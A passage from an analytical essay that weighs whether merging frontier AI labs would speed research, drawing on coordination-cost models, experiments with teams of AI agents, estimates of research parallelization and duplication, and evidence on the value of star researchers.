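L is competence, which is 1.8 for these coders because they write code well and prose badly. The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is what remains after people split their attention among colleagues. It depends on y, the workers' ability to coordinate, which is 0.75 for the coders. When y is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows.

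In a firm of six workers, each worker produces 1.8 × 4.48 × 0.615, or 4.96, so two such firms together produce 59.5. If the firms merge, each of the twelve workers produces 1.8 × 5.03 × 0.527, or 4.77, and the merged firm produces 57.2. The merger raises output per worker by 12% through better division of labor but lowers it by 14% through divided attention, so total output falls by about 4%.

Imas and colleagues invented these numbers and call the formula a little ad hoc. It gives a best firm size of 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, which is six for the coders, so merging two firms of that size must reduce output. If y were 0.82 instead of 0.75, the merged firm would produce slightly more than the separate firms. The formula also implies that a lab of 1,000 such people would produce more if it split into firms of six. It evidently leaves out some of the reasons large labs stay together, such as the use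 of one enormous cluster of chips. The example shows that a merger can lower output even when everyone keeps working just as hard, but it doesn't show how likely this is.

Managers help in the model, but not enough to reverse the result. Imas and colleagues add writers, whose strengths complement the coders', and then two coordinators who are bad at both coding and writing but have a y of 0.97. With one coordinator in each firm, the best size rises from six to seven. Two firms of seven produce 182.0, compared with 175.7 for a merged firm of 14.

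When y is above 1, each additional worker raises everyone's output, and the best team size has no limit. AI agents do not seem to have reached that point. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. More recent systems are much larger. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Imas and colleagues cite, said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. He credited the rest to what single agents can do over long periods.

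Zarov and colleagues measured the cost of coordination directly. They trained a mid-sized model to run small organizations in which one copy, the "CEO", hires up to eight other copies as specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read any other's full working record. They all receive the same reward, and a deadline makes it worthwhile to work in parallel.

In 12,852 runs of long tasks, mostly building software or placing bets, coordination activities such as messages, hiring and the shared archive took up 12% of working time with one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. If every agent had talked to every other and each link had taken the same amount of time, the share would have grown from 12% for two agents (the CEO and one specialist) to 96% for nine. In a pure reporting tree, it would have grown to 21%. The real organizations were much closer to a tree.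 The CEO took up little of the specialists' time, and most of the growth came from specialists coordinating with one another.

On these figures, a team of nine agents has 4.5 times as many agents as a team of two, but only about 3.6 times as much time for other work. The percentages depend on what counts as coordination. Treating the shared archive as ordinary work would cut the average share of time each agent spends coordinating from 21% to 12.5%. Some of this time is useful, because agents that hardly coordinated also did worse than average. The larger teams earned the highest rewards when they spent 15% to 20% of their time coordinating, well below their average of 30%.

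In tests, the best team size varied with the work. On difficult mathematical proofs, a single agent scored 24%, a CEO with up to four specialists scored 45%, and a CEO with up to eight scored 39%. On professional office work, scores kept rising as the team grew, from 21% to 37%. On hard programming problems, they rose from 28% for a single agent to 35% with two specialists, then fell to 24% with eight.

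The researchers also compared the eight-specialist organization with eight agents that worked separately, with another copy of the model choosing one of their answers. The average scores over 14 tests differed by less than a point. The organization did better where someone had to divide up the work or combine the results, and the separate agents did better on a web-search test, where one success in eight attempts was often enough and easy to recognize. The organization's main advantage was speed, as it needed only a little over half the time.

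The growth of code output with team size also bears on whether Brooks's law carries over to research. On tasks with a fixed specification, the number of lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power of 0.31, so eight specialists wrote 1.9 times as much as one. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, and eight wrote 3.9 times as much. The number of specialists leaves out the CEO, so output proportional to the total number of agents would give an exponent of about 0.73. Output on open-ended tasks therefore grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. One would expect this if newcomers help more when they can pursue their own approach, although lines of code measure the volume of work and not its value.

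During training, the organizations also moved toward something like a surgical team. The CEO increasingly appointed a lead engineer, who wrote the central part of the program. The lead spent 6.5% of its actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, who read the lead's working record 15 times as often as they read one another's.

### Whether AI makes the best team smaller or larger

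In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that the best size for a team of people falls as their AI agents improve. Each person gets through more work, which gives colleagues more to keep track of, so coordination takes more time. In the simple model where everyone talks to everyone, the best group size falls from about 50 to about 25 if each link takes 2% of a person's time instead of 1%. Liang assumes that people must still specify and check a constant share of the decisions, though automated tests could take over some of the checking, and agents that learned during a task would need fewer instructions.

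*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) also predicts smaller teams, but only after a period of growth, and for a reason unrelated to communication. In its model, a laboratory combines a leader's judgment with work that either people or AI can do. As AI makes the work cheaper, the leader takes on more of it, which at first creates jobs for people too. With the paper's benchmark values, a laboratory in which AI does half the tasks takes on about 4.5 times as much work as before and employs 2.2 times as many people besides the leader. Employment peaks when AI does about 93% of the tasks, and if AI could eventually do all of them, only the leader would remain.

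The data do not yet show such a change. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect on the number of authors through 2025. Quantitative social scientists, the group for which he had survey evidence, adopted coding agents in large numbers only at the end of that year, so his result is more a baseline for later comparison than a test of the model.

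Scientists seem to have changed how they divide their work. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) analyzed statements of what each author did in 117,211 *PLOS ONE* articles. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer co-authors took part in each task than the earlier trend predicted, and individual researchers covered a narrower range of tasks. Other changes in those years may have contributed, since the study compares periods and does not observe who used AI. If people share fewer tasks, they have fewer details to agree on, so a team of a given size should need less coordination.

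The change occurred mainly in new teams whose members had never worked together, while established teams hardly altered their habits. A merged lab that kept its old teams together would avoid much disruption, but on this evidence it would also be slow to reorganize around AI. New teams drawn from several labs might adapt sooner, but their members would have to learn to work together.

Imas and colleagues make the main opposing argument. In their formula, more skillful workers produce more at every firm size, but only better coordination changes the best size. If AI tools that summarize work, answer questions about it and find overlaps raised y from 0.75 to 0.9, the best size would rise from six to about 16. They expect improving AI may shrink firms at first, as managers get more done with agents, and enlarge them later if agents become much better at coordinating.

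Liang disagrees with Imas and colleagues about whether a more productive colleague takes more work to keep up with. Suppose each researcher's agents produce three times as many experimental results. If colleagues have to read all of them, the share of a researcher's time spent keeping up with each colleague rises from 1% to 3%, and the best size for a group in which everyone talks to everyone falls from about 50 to about 17. If other agents condense the results so well that reading them takes no longer than before, the best size remains about 50. In a merged lab, an agent that had read every team's records could also tell a researcher that a former rival had already tried an idea, without the two having to meet. But the organizations that Zarov and colleagues trained still spent 30% of their time on coordination when they had eight specialists, even though every agent could read every other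 agent's complete record.

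## Duplicated work and the falling returns to more researchers

A merged lab could fall well short of three times the progress even if it lost no time to coordination. If two teams each spend a month finding the same way to make training 5% faster, training still ends up only 5% faster.

The parallelization exponent, λ, covers duplicated work and every other reason why more simultaneous effort brings less than proportional progress. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on λ, though hardly anyone has measured it for AI research.

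### Where the values of λ come from

The growth economist Charles Jones gave λ its present role in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, but the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen severalfold since 1950 and growth had not sped up. Jones used λ to account for duplicated effort and β to account for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, call his equation the workhorse of the field. Writers on AI adapted the equation by replacing economy-wide technology with the quality of algorithms.

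Historical data can't easily separate λ from β. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, the formula implies that technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that percentage. Suppose effort has grown at 40% a year and technology at 20%. Then λ/β is one half, which is consistent with both a λ of 1 and a β of 2, and a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1. But a merger that tripled research effort would immediately triple the rate of progress under the first pair of values and multiply it by 1.73 under the second.

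Forecasters have therefore mostly picked a value. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which simulates how AI could automate its own development, uses 0.7 as a best guess. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* tests 0.1 in the same model. In an online discussion of how fast a company staffed by AI could do research, one participant used 0.4, about the harshest penalty they had heard of, which they believed came from studies of software engineering.

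| Where the value appears | λ | Tripled effort multiplies progress by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | 0.7 | 2.16 | Best guess |
| Online discussion of AI-staffed companies | 0.4 | 1.55 | Recollection of software studies |
| *Increased Parallelization Penalty* | 0.1 | 1.12 | Chosen to test the model |

None of the three was measured in AI research. The 0.4 is the most closely tied to data, but the data are about programmers, and studies of programmers disagree even on whether output per person rises or falls with team size.

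The AI Futures Project's model treats coding, research taste and experiment compute separately. Coding makes experiments quicker to carry out, research taste makes each experiment more valuable, and extra coding helps less and less as experiment compute runs short. In such a model, some of what a single λ would count as crowding is instead the effect of a chip shortage. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) states that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model from October, still uses a single exponent, raising total research labor to the power λ.

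A bad guess about λ may be tolerable in a forecast of when AI will automate most work. In Davidson's model, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years from 2040, or by two years from 2027 under his more aggressive settings. New data on computing power and algorithms have since moved the model's 2040 date by more than five years, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The estimated effect of a merger depends on far fewer other factors, and the same change in λ reduces the gain in the best lab's pace from 100% to 12%.

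Estimates of λ based on spending can also be too low for predicting the effect of a merger. When a field's budget triples, the extra demand for researchers raises pay, so headcount less than triples. If pay rises by half, headcount only doubles. If output also doubles, λ is 1 when measured against headcount but 0.63 when measured against spending. The average quality of researchers may also fall, because a growing field has to hire people it would once have turned down. Neither effect applies to a merger, which brings in researchers whom another frontier lab has already chosen and is already paying. This is a reason to expect a merger's λ to be somewhat higher than these estimates.

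In *Research Groups: How Big Should They Be?* (2015), Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker came closer to measuring a single organization's returns by comparing the output of 398 heads of life-science laboratories in the United Kingdom with the size of their groups. Bigger groups published more papers, but a group twice as large published less than twice as many, and group size had very little to do with how often other scientists cited the work. They concluded that funders would get more from many small groups, unless a postdoc or doctoral student costs less than a fifth as much as the head of a laboratory.

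Successful scientists attract money and students, so part of the advantage of large groups probably comes from their leaders, and the true returns to adding people may be even lower than measured. But a laboratory grows by adding junior members under one head, whereas three merging AI labs would bring their senior researchers with them. The British figures are therefore a better guide to one lab tripling its junior hiring than to a merger.

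### Independent search

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, offer a model in which falling returns follow from the search itself and need no guessed exponent. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. Each apple is one possible improvement. People find unpicked apples at a rate r, and x is the effort they put in. The share of the apples they have found is then

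1 − e^(−rx).

The product rx describes how thoroughly they have searched. They have found about 10% of the apples when rx is 0.1, about 63% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3.

Three equal groups now search the same tree, and none knows where the others have looked. If each group alone would leave a share q of the apples unpicked, the second group finds q times as many new apples as the first, because the first has already picked the rest of what the second would have found. The third finds q² times as many as the first. Tripling the effort therefore multiplies the number of apples found by 1 + q + q².

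| Thoroughness of one group's search (rx) | Share it finds | Three groups find together | Multiplier | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 2.7 | 0.91 |
| 0.38 | 32% | 68% | 2.2 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 1.5 | 0.37 |

In this model, λ depends on what share of the available improvements a single lab finds in the period. Davidson's 0.7 would suit a problem on which the lab finds about a third of them, and the more pessimistic 0.4 would suit one on which it finds nearly two thirds. Extra people would therefore add much more to a new line of research than to, say, the hundredth attempt to speed up code that every lab has already tuned.

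The formula also gives the same curve for two different causes of falling returns. Cunningham and Shetty's pickers can see which apples have gone, and their returns fall because the remaining ones are harder to find. In the version with three groups that cannot see one another's baskets, returns fall because people pick the same apples twice. The difference matters for a merger because a common plan can prevent duplicate picks but cannot make the remaining apples easier to find.

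Counting apples may understate the value of later work. Cunningham and Shetty reconcile their model with Jones's equation by letting the last apples count for more than the first. Suppose every halving of the unpicked share is an equal step forward, so that going from 100% unpicked to 50% counts the same as going from 2% to 1%. Three times the effort then produces three times as many steps, however thoroughly people have already searched. Which way of counting suits AI research depends on whether late discoveries, which are rarer, also tend to be bigger.

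Some late improvements have been large. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, its entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, cut the time by 21% in October 2024, when the record already stood at 31 minutes. Other records came from changes that involved no new idea, such as lowering a single numerical setting from 30 to 15.

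AI agents look for the same improvements as human researchers but can find only the easier ones. In March 2026 an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and found about 20 that helped, which together gave an 11% improvement. He described them as real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty judge that agents at that time could advance a well-studied problem as far as a professional would in a week to a month before getting stuck. Running the agent again doesn't add another week's worth of progress, because the first run has already found most of the improvements the agent can find.

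This affects how much a merger gains by pooling agents. Suppose agents can reach half of all the apples, and one lab's agents have already picked 90% of those. Tripling the number of agents raises their total from 45% of all the apples to just under 50%, a gain of 11%. The upper half remains for people or the next generation of models. Agents have improved a great deal since March 2026 and can reach higher, but three labs with equally good agents would still reach about the same height after merging.

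### A ceiling on useful effort

If Trammell is right that research can absorb only as much effort as the available tools can divide and recombine, the usual formula applies only up to that limit. Researchers added beyond it would contribute nothing until the tools improve, so even the smoothly diminishing returns that λ describes would overstate their contribution.

He sees two separate causes in AI research. One is that some experiments have to follow one another, and more chips allow more training runs at once without making any single run finish sooner. A 12-month project might spend four months on training runs that must be done in sequence. If tripling the staff cuts the other eight months to two and two thirds, the project still takes six and two thirds months, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Adding more researchers could never make it more than three times as fast, because the sequential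 runs would still take four months.

The other cause is that researchers have to make plans that don't repeat one another's, learn from one another's results and fit everything together. Serial depth slows three separate labs and one merged lab alike, but the limit on planning and integration may apply to each organization separately. Suppose the available tools let one management make good use of 1,500 researchers. Three separate labs of 1,000 are all below that limit, so all 3,000 people do useful work, apart from what they duplicate. If the labs merged under one management with the same tools, half of the researchers would be surplus. To avoid this, the merged lab would have to keep its three divisions largely independent, and would then give up much of the planning that was supposed to prevent duplication.

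A test of coding agents shows how hard it is to raise the limit on useful parallel work. *Claim Plane* (2026) had two AI agents change the same software at once. Each declared beforehand which parts it would alter, so that a coordinating program could make one wait if their changes would conflict. This more than doubled the share of pairs whose combined work passed its tests, compared with letting both agents work freely. But the program made one agent wait in nearly every case, even when there was no conflict to prevent, which removed most of the benefit of having two. A more flexible version blocked more than half of its runs because agents kept trying to change parts they had not declared.

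Trammell focuses mainly on what happens once AI automates research and the number of researchers can keep multiplying. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, argues that better algorithms could then speed up research enough to overcome diminishing returns. Trammell argues that this conclusion fully holds if the tools for parallel work improve at least as fast as research effort grows. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without accelerating forever. A merger needs only one increase in the amount of research that can usefully be done in parallel, but it needs that increase immediately.

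Nobody knows where the ceiling is, but Trammell proposes a way to find it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making nanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. All groups would start from the same program, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas couldn't be mistaken for the effect of crowding, a confusion that spoils historical estimates. If ten agents made training 4% more efficient in a day and 30 agents made it 7% more efficient, λ would be about 0.5 over that range. The ceiling would be the point at which further agents add nothing, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far it can move.

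Another approach would be to go through the speedrun's history and check which of the 77 improvements depended on earlier ones. A bigger group could have found many of them at the same time if most work in any order, but not if each works only on top of the one before.

*GitSwarm* (2026) is close to Trammell's experiment. Its agents spend hours on research tasks, including one based on Karpathy's small language model NanoChat, and keep their experiments in a shared repository where later agents can build on them. Results improved over time on some tasks, but this alone doesn't show how much the agents benefited from one another's discoveries. Measuring that would require tracing which earlier experiments each later decision relied on, or running the same number of agents without the repository.

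Even a clean result would apply only loosely to human researchers, because copies of one model make the same mistakes and tend to produce the same ideas. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. A λ measured on identical agents would then be lower than the λ for 3,000 people with different training and opinions.

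### What separate labs repeat

Researchers can at least ask colleagues in their own lab whether something has already been tried, but they usually cannot ask people at other labs. Suppose each of three labs finds 10% of the available improvements in a year, never repeats its own work, and searches independently of the others. Together they find 27% of the improvements, because more than one lab finds some of them. A merged lab that avoided all duplication would find 30%, which is 11% more. If each lab finds 30%, the three separate labs together find 66% and the merged lab would find 90%, which is 37% more.

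Real labs hire from the same universities, read the same papers and run into the same bottlenecks, so they are likely to try the same promising ideas first rather than search at random. In the extreme case, all three find the same 30%, and a perfect plan would triple their combined discoveries.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unusually visible case of two labs doing the same work. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, holds that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true-or-false values to the variables satisfies a long list of conditions. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to October 16.

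The two results overlap almost completely. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI's method does too, and it also covers problems with longer conditions. Both companies checked their proofs by computer, so neither needed the other's proof as confirmation.

A merged lab could have run just one of these efforts and used the other model for something else, but it would not have had the result sooner. Duplication of this kind wastes computing power and attention. A merger recovers time only if the freed researchers' next project is worth doing, and that project would be one that one of the labs had ranked second.

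One coincidence is weak evidence of how often labs repeat each other in their main work. The hypothesis was among the best-known open questions in computer science, and every lab with a strong mathematical model had a reason to try it, but there is no public list of the improvements that would make training cheaper. Labs could overlap less in that work because each has its own software and data, or more because none of them knows what the others have ruled out. Duplicated failures are even harder to count, because labs eventually find out when they have made the same discovery but may never learn that they wasted a month on the same dead end.

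### What labs already learn from one another

The same episode shows how quickly a result can spread once it is public. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that by October 28, two days after the announcements, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A rival lab that had been working on the problem could have stopped that week.

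On September 1, OpenAI began the work that led to its Navier–Stokes proof, after its researchers heard a rumor that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI spent millions of dollars running a new internal model on the remaining problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumor did part of what a shared plan would have done, by steering OpenAI away from problems it believed were solved. But it also set off a large new effort, and the announcement a week later led to a dispute over credit.

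Labs publish mathematical results for prestige, but methods for training models bring revenue and spread more slowly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the available evidence on how they spread. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some of them with several times less computing power. Part of the explanation may be that once one lab has shown that an approach works, others are willing to put a lot of effort into it.

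Open work spreads furthest. Muon came out of the speedrun in October 2024, and the makers of several large models have since adopted it, including those of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The speedrun has also benefited from outside work, and some of its largest gains, of around 30% each, came from techniques that people had developed elsewhere.

These lags give a rough estimate of s, the share of other labs' findings that arrives in time to be useful. Suppose a new method is useful for two years before something better replaces it. If rivals need seven months to copy it, they can use it for 17 of the 24 months, so s is about 0.7. If they must then train a new model for three months before they benefit, s falls to a little under 0.6. The formula given earlier for three equal labs implies that coordination costs of 19% would cancel the gain from merging in the first case, and costs of 28%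 would in the second. Both percentages are probably somewhat low, because the seven months start when a lab releases its system, and the lab may have used the method privately before then.

Copying also duplicates work. The academics who reproduced AlphaFold 2 spent months working out what DeepMind already knew, though this took fewer resources than the original research. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less computing power than the leaders, still spend much more of it on experiments than on training their final models. They would not need to if they could simply take what the frontier labs had learned. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, particularly since the leaders also learn from everyone else.

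Distillation is a second kind of borrowing, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the computing power needed severalfold. But the company gets a better model without learning how its rival built the original, so distillation helps research less than it helps products.

Duplication raises the estimated gain from merging, while spillovers lower it. Suppose two equal labs each make one unit of findings a year. For each lab, a share d of the rival's findings repeats its own, and a share s arrives in time to be useful. Each lab can then use 1 + s(1 − d) units. A merged lab can use 2 units if it avoids all duplication and moves the researchers this frees to equally good ideas. The table gives the ratio of these two amounts.

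| | No overlap (d = 0) | 30% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spreads (s = 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half spreads | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| 90% spreads | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.47 |

The merger's advantage shrinks down each column, as more knowledge leaks between the labs, and grows across each row, as their research overlaps more. Overlap increases the advantage because a lab learns little from a rival that keeps making the same discoveries. The figures are upper limits because no plan catches every repeat and coordination costs have not yet been subtracted. They also replace the multiplier based on λ, which already includes duplication, so applying both would count it twice.

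The two shares are also related. A lab that hears of a result early can drop its own attempt, so faster leaks reduce overlap too, and labs with good sources of gossip end up toward the lower left of the table. Secrecy has the opposite effect on both shares, so the more secretive the frontier labs have become since they stopped publishing their key methods, the more a merger would save.

AI agents could increase the overlap further. If Trammell is right that copies of a model share its biases, a lab whose agents propose most of its experiments will tend to get the same suggestions repeatedly, and two labs whose models learned from similar data may get similar ones. A common plan could then remove more repetition. But a merged lab that used a single model for all its agents would still have to keep thousands of copies from proposing the same experiments.

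## How much top researchers add, alone and together

The argument for a small core team picked from several labs depends on two separate claims. The first is that a few researchers are far better than their colleagues, a difference that headcounts don't measure. The second is that the best researchers achieve more when they work in one place. If only the first is true, a merger moves top researchers around without speeding up the field.

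### Pay and ability

Frontier labs pay as though ability varied enormously. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the most sought-after researchers earn over $30 million a year, while most of their colleagues earn about $1 million and a typical academic postdoc earns about $50,000. If pay were proportional to ability, one star would be worth 30 ordinary frontier researchers, and 30 stars would be worth 900.

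Epoch AI argues that a large gap in pay could come from a gap in ability many times smaller. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger quantity of good work cannot replace the best. Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got nearly all the attention. A slightly better plumber gets no such reward, because a plumber can fix only one sink at a time.

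AI research meets the first condition because ChatGPT runs on a handful of models, so a single improvement can reach its almost one billion users. If a lab earns $30 billion a year, and hiring the best candidate instead of the second best would raise that by 0.1%, the lab could pay the best candidate up to $30 million more. Labs that believe they are racing for a far larger prize will pay even more for a small improvement in their chances.

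To show that AI research also meets the second condition, Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something from two of them. A superstar with slightly better judgment learns something from three, which gives the lab 50% more findings. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all learn the same two things.

The example assumes that the very good researchers all learn from the same experiments. If each instead learned from two of the ten at random, two such researchers would together learn from 3.6 on average, more than the superstar does. Whether several very good researchers can replace a superstar therefore depends on how differently they think, as well as how good the superstar is.

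The same example shows when a merger would help. If three labs each run ten different experiments and only one lab employs a superstar, they separately learn 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 things. If they merge and the superstar studies all 30 experiments, they learn nine, or 29% more. If each lab already has a superstar, they learn nine whether they merge or not. Merging for this reason helps only if top researchers are so rare that some labs have none, and if one person can study 30 experiments as carefully as ten. Epoch AI also notes that one more superstar may add little where there are already many.

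Some of top researchers' pay is for things other than research ability. Many of them manage teams, and they know the results of expensive experiments that a new employer has not run. A merger would give the combined lab those results without anyone having to change jobs.

The gap in ability could still be large. A hundredfold difference in pay could reflect a researcher who is twice as good as the median or one who is a hundred times as good. Epoch AI knew of no good way to measure the difference in ability, since the available tests used small, isolated tasks.

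### Differences in research taste

The AI Futures Project surveyed 12 people about how much research taste varies. Its forecasting model gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000, 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, meaning that this person learns as much from one experiment as the median researcher learns from 3.7. The respondents also estimated that taste rises about as steeply among the top tenth of researchers as it does between the middle and the top, with no sharp jump for the very best. Twelve opinions are weak evidence, but they suggest the gap between the best and the median is much closer to threefold than to thirtyfold.

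These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a core team would gain by recruiting from three labs instead of one. The model assumes that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. The best 300 of 1,000 researchers would then average about 1.7 times the median taste, and the best 300 of 3,000 about 2.1 times. Choosing from three labs would raise the team's average taste by just over a quarter, though the best individual among 3,000 would be only about 14% better than the best among 1,000.

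A simple average may understate how much the people at the top matter. Someone who sets a whole lab's direction affects every experiment it runs, whereas a junior researcher with the same taste affects only a few.

The estimate also assumes that the merged lab could identify the best 300. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of research judgment based on how experienced researchers had scored proposals for AI safety projects. Even after discussing the proposals and dropping some comparisons, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A narrower method, using only pairs in which one further researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%, but it covered just 50 of the 92 pairs. Judging a person by a career of such choices should be easier than judging one proposal, but the lab would still choose some of the wrong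 people.

In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provided a more direct measurement. It set eight research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so a poor programmer with good ideas was at no disadvantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. *TasteVal* defined taste by the chip time a participant needed to reach a given score, so someone who needed 20 hours to match another person's 40-hour result had twice the taste.

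Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in the experts' performance but give no individual scores. Even individual scores would not have shown how much the experts differ in ability, because each expert made only one attempt. A person who happened to find a good idea in the first few hours would look much better than an equally able one who found it on the third day. Separating skill from luck would require the same people to try several tasks.

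The transcripts show that the strongest experts all used their first experiment to measure how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Colleagues can learn this habit. If much of good taste consists of such habits, a few excellent researchers could raise the standard of a whole merged lab, although they could also spread the habits without a merger, by writing them down or changing jobs.

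The tasks left little room for the kind of originality that makes researchers famous. By Jaffe and Sherburn's classification, 72% of the experts' final submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing method, 8% substantially altered one, and none introduced a wholly new component. The problems were also chosen in advance, so TasteVal does not measure the judgment involved in choosing one, as OpenAI did when it bet on reasoning models. Researchers may differ much more in that judgment.

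A gap can look wide on one measure and narrow on another, as the AI models in the same test show. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times the efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But with its full budget, its final score was only 14% further above a naive solution's than the experts' scores were. A researcher with twice the taste may likewise reach a result in half the time without ending up with a much better one. The time saved could still be very valuable in a race to release a model first.

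These models also weaken the case for gathering human experts, at least for designing experiments. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including pay. When every researcher can consult a model that designs experiments at least as well as the best available expert, differences in that skill between researchers matter less. Epoch AI nonetheless expects star researchers to become more valuable, because people with deep intuition and years of experience managing research will direct more AI agents. Both could happen if people still choose the problems while models design the experiments.

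### Losing a star colleague

Good scientists tend to choose good colleagues, so comparing strong and weak teams cannot show whether colleagues make one another better. Economists have therefore looked for events that separated scientists or brought them together for reasons unrelated to their work.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied how a star scientist's sudden death affected coauthors' output. From a list of 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, they identified 112 who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a medical-school coauthor, and matched the coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived. After the star died, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5% to 8%. The drop took three or four years to become clear, and output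 never recovered.

Each star had 47 such coauthors on average. If each coauthor's output fell by 5% to 8%, the group lost the output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to the star's own work. The best researchers evidently do raise their colleagues' output, but the effect on any one colleague is modest and far smaller than the differences in pay between AI researchers.

The pattern of losses suggests that stars help colleagues more by supplying ideas than by helping them get grants and jobs. Coauthors did not lose more if the star had sat on grant panels or was especially well funded. They did lose more if the star was heavily cited, and those whose research topics were closest to the star's lost 12.2%. Coauthors who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list had no measurable loss. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out other favors, such as influence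 with journal editors.

Coauthors who worked at the same institution as the star lost no more than those elsewhere. This seems to count against bringing people together, though the institution may have compensated the star's local coauthors, for example with laboratory space.

A much larger shock led to the same finding about location. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scholars from German universities. By the end of 1934, physics had lost 13.6% of its researchers, chemistry 13.1% and mathematics 18.3%, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many people and others none. In a draft of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) tracked the remaining scientists at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing colleagues had no detectable effect on their output, even when those colleagues shared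 their specialty. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), concludes that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of colleagues at their own university.

In the 2008 draft, Waldinger estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality cut an average scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Only the loss of coauthors from the previous four years had an effect. Losing a high-quality coauthor also reduced the papers a scientist wrote without that person, so the drop went beyond lost joint work. These percentages are larger than those for American life scientists, perhaps because scientists in the 1930s had fewer collaborators and depended more on each.

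Students were an exception to the finding about departments. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local faculty was very important for doctoral students, who did not yet have a professional network elsewhere. If the same holds in AI, junior researchers in a merged lab would gain the most when senior people arrive from its former rivals.

Sharing an employer matters more for top researchers at frontier labs than it did for professors. Professors in different cities could write to each other about unpublished work, meet at conferences and publish together. Researchers at rival labs need a common employer to collaborate this way on their most valuable results, so a merger could create useful partnerships that academics would have formed anyway.

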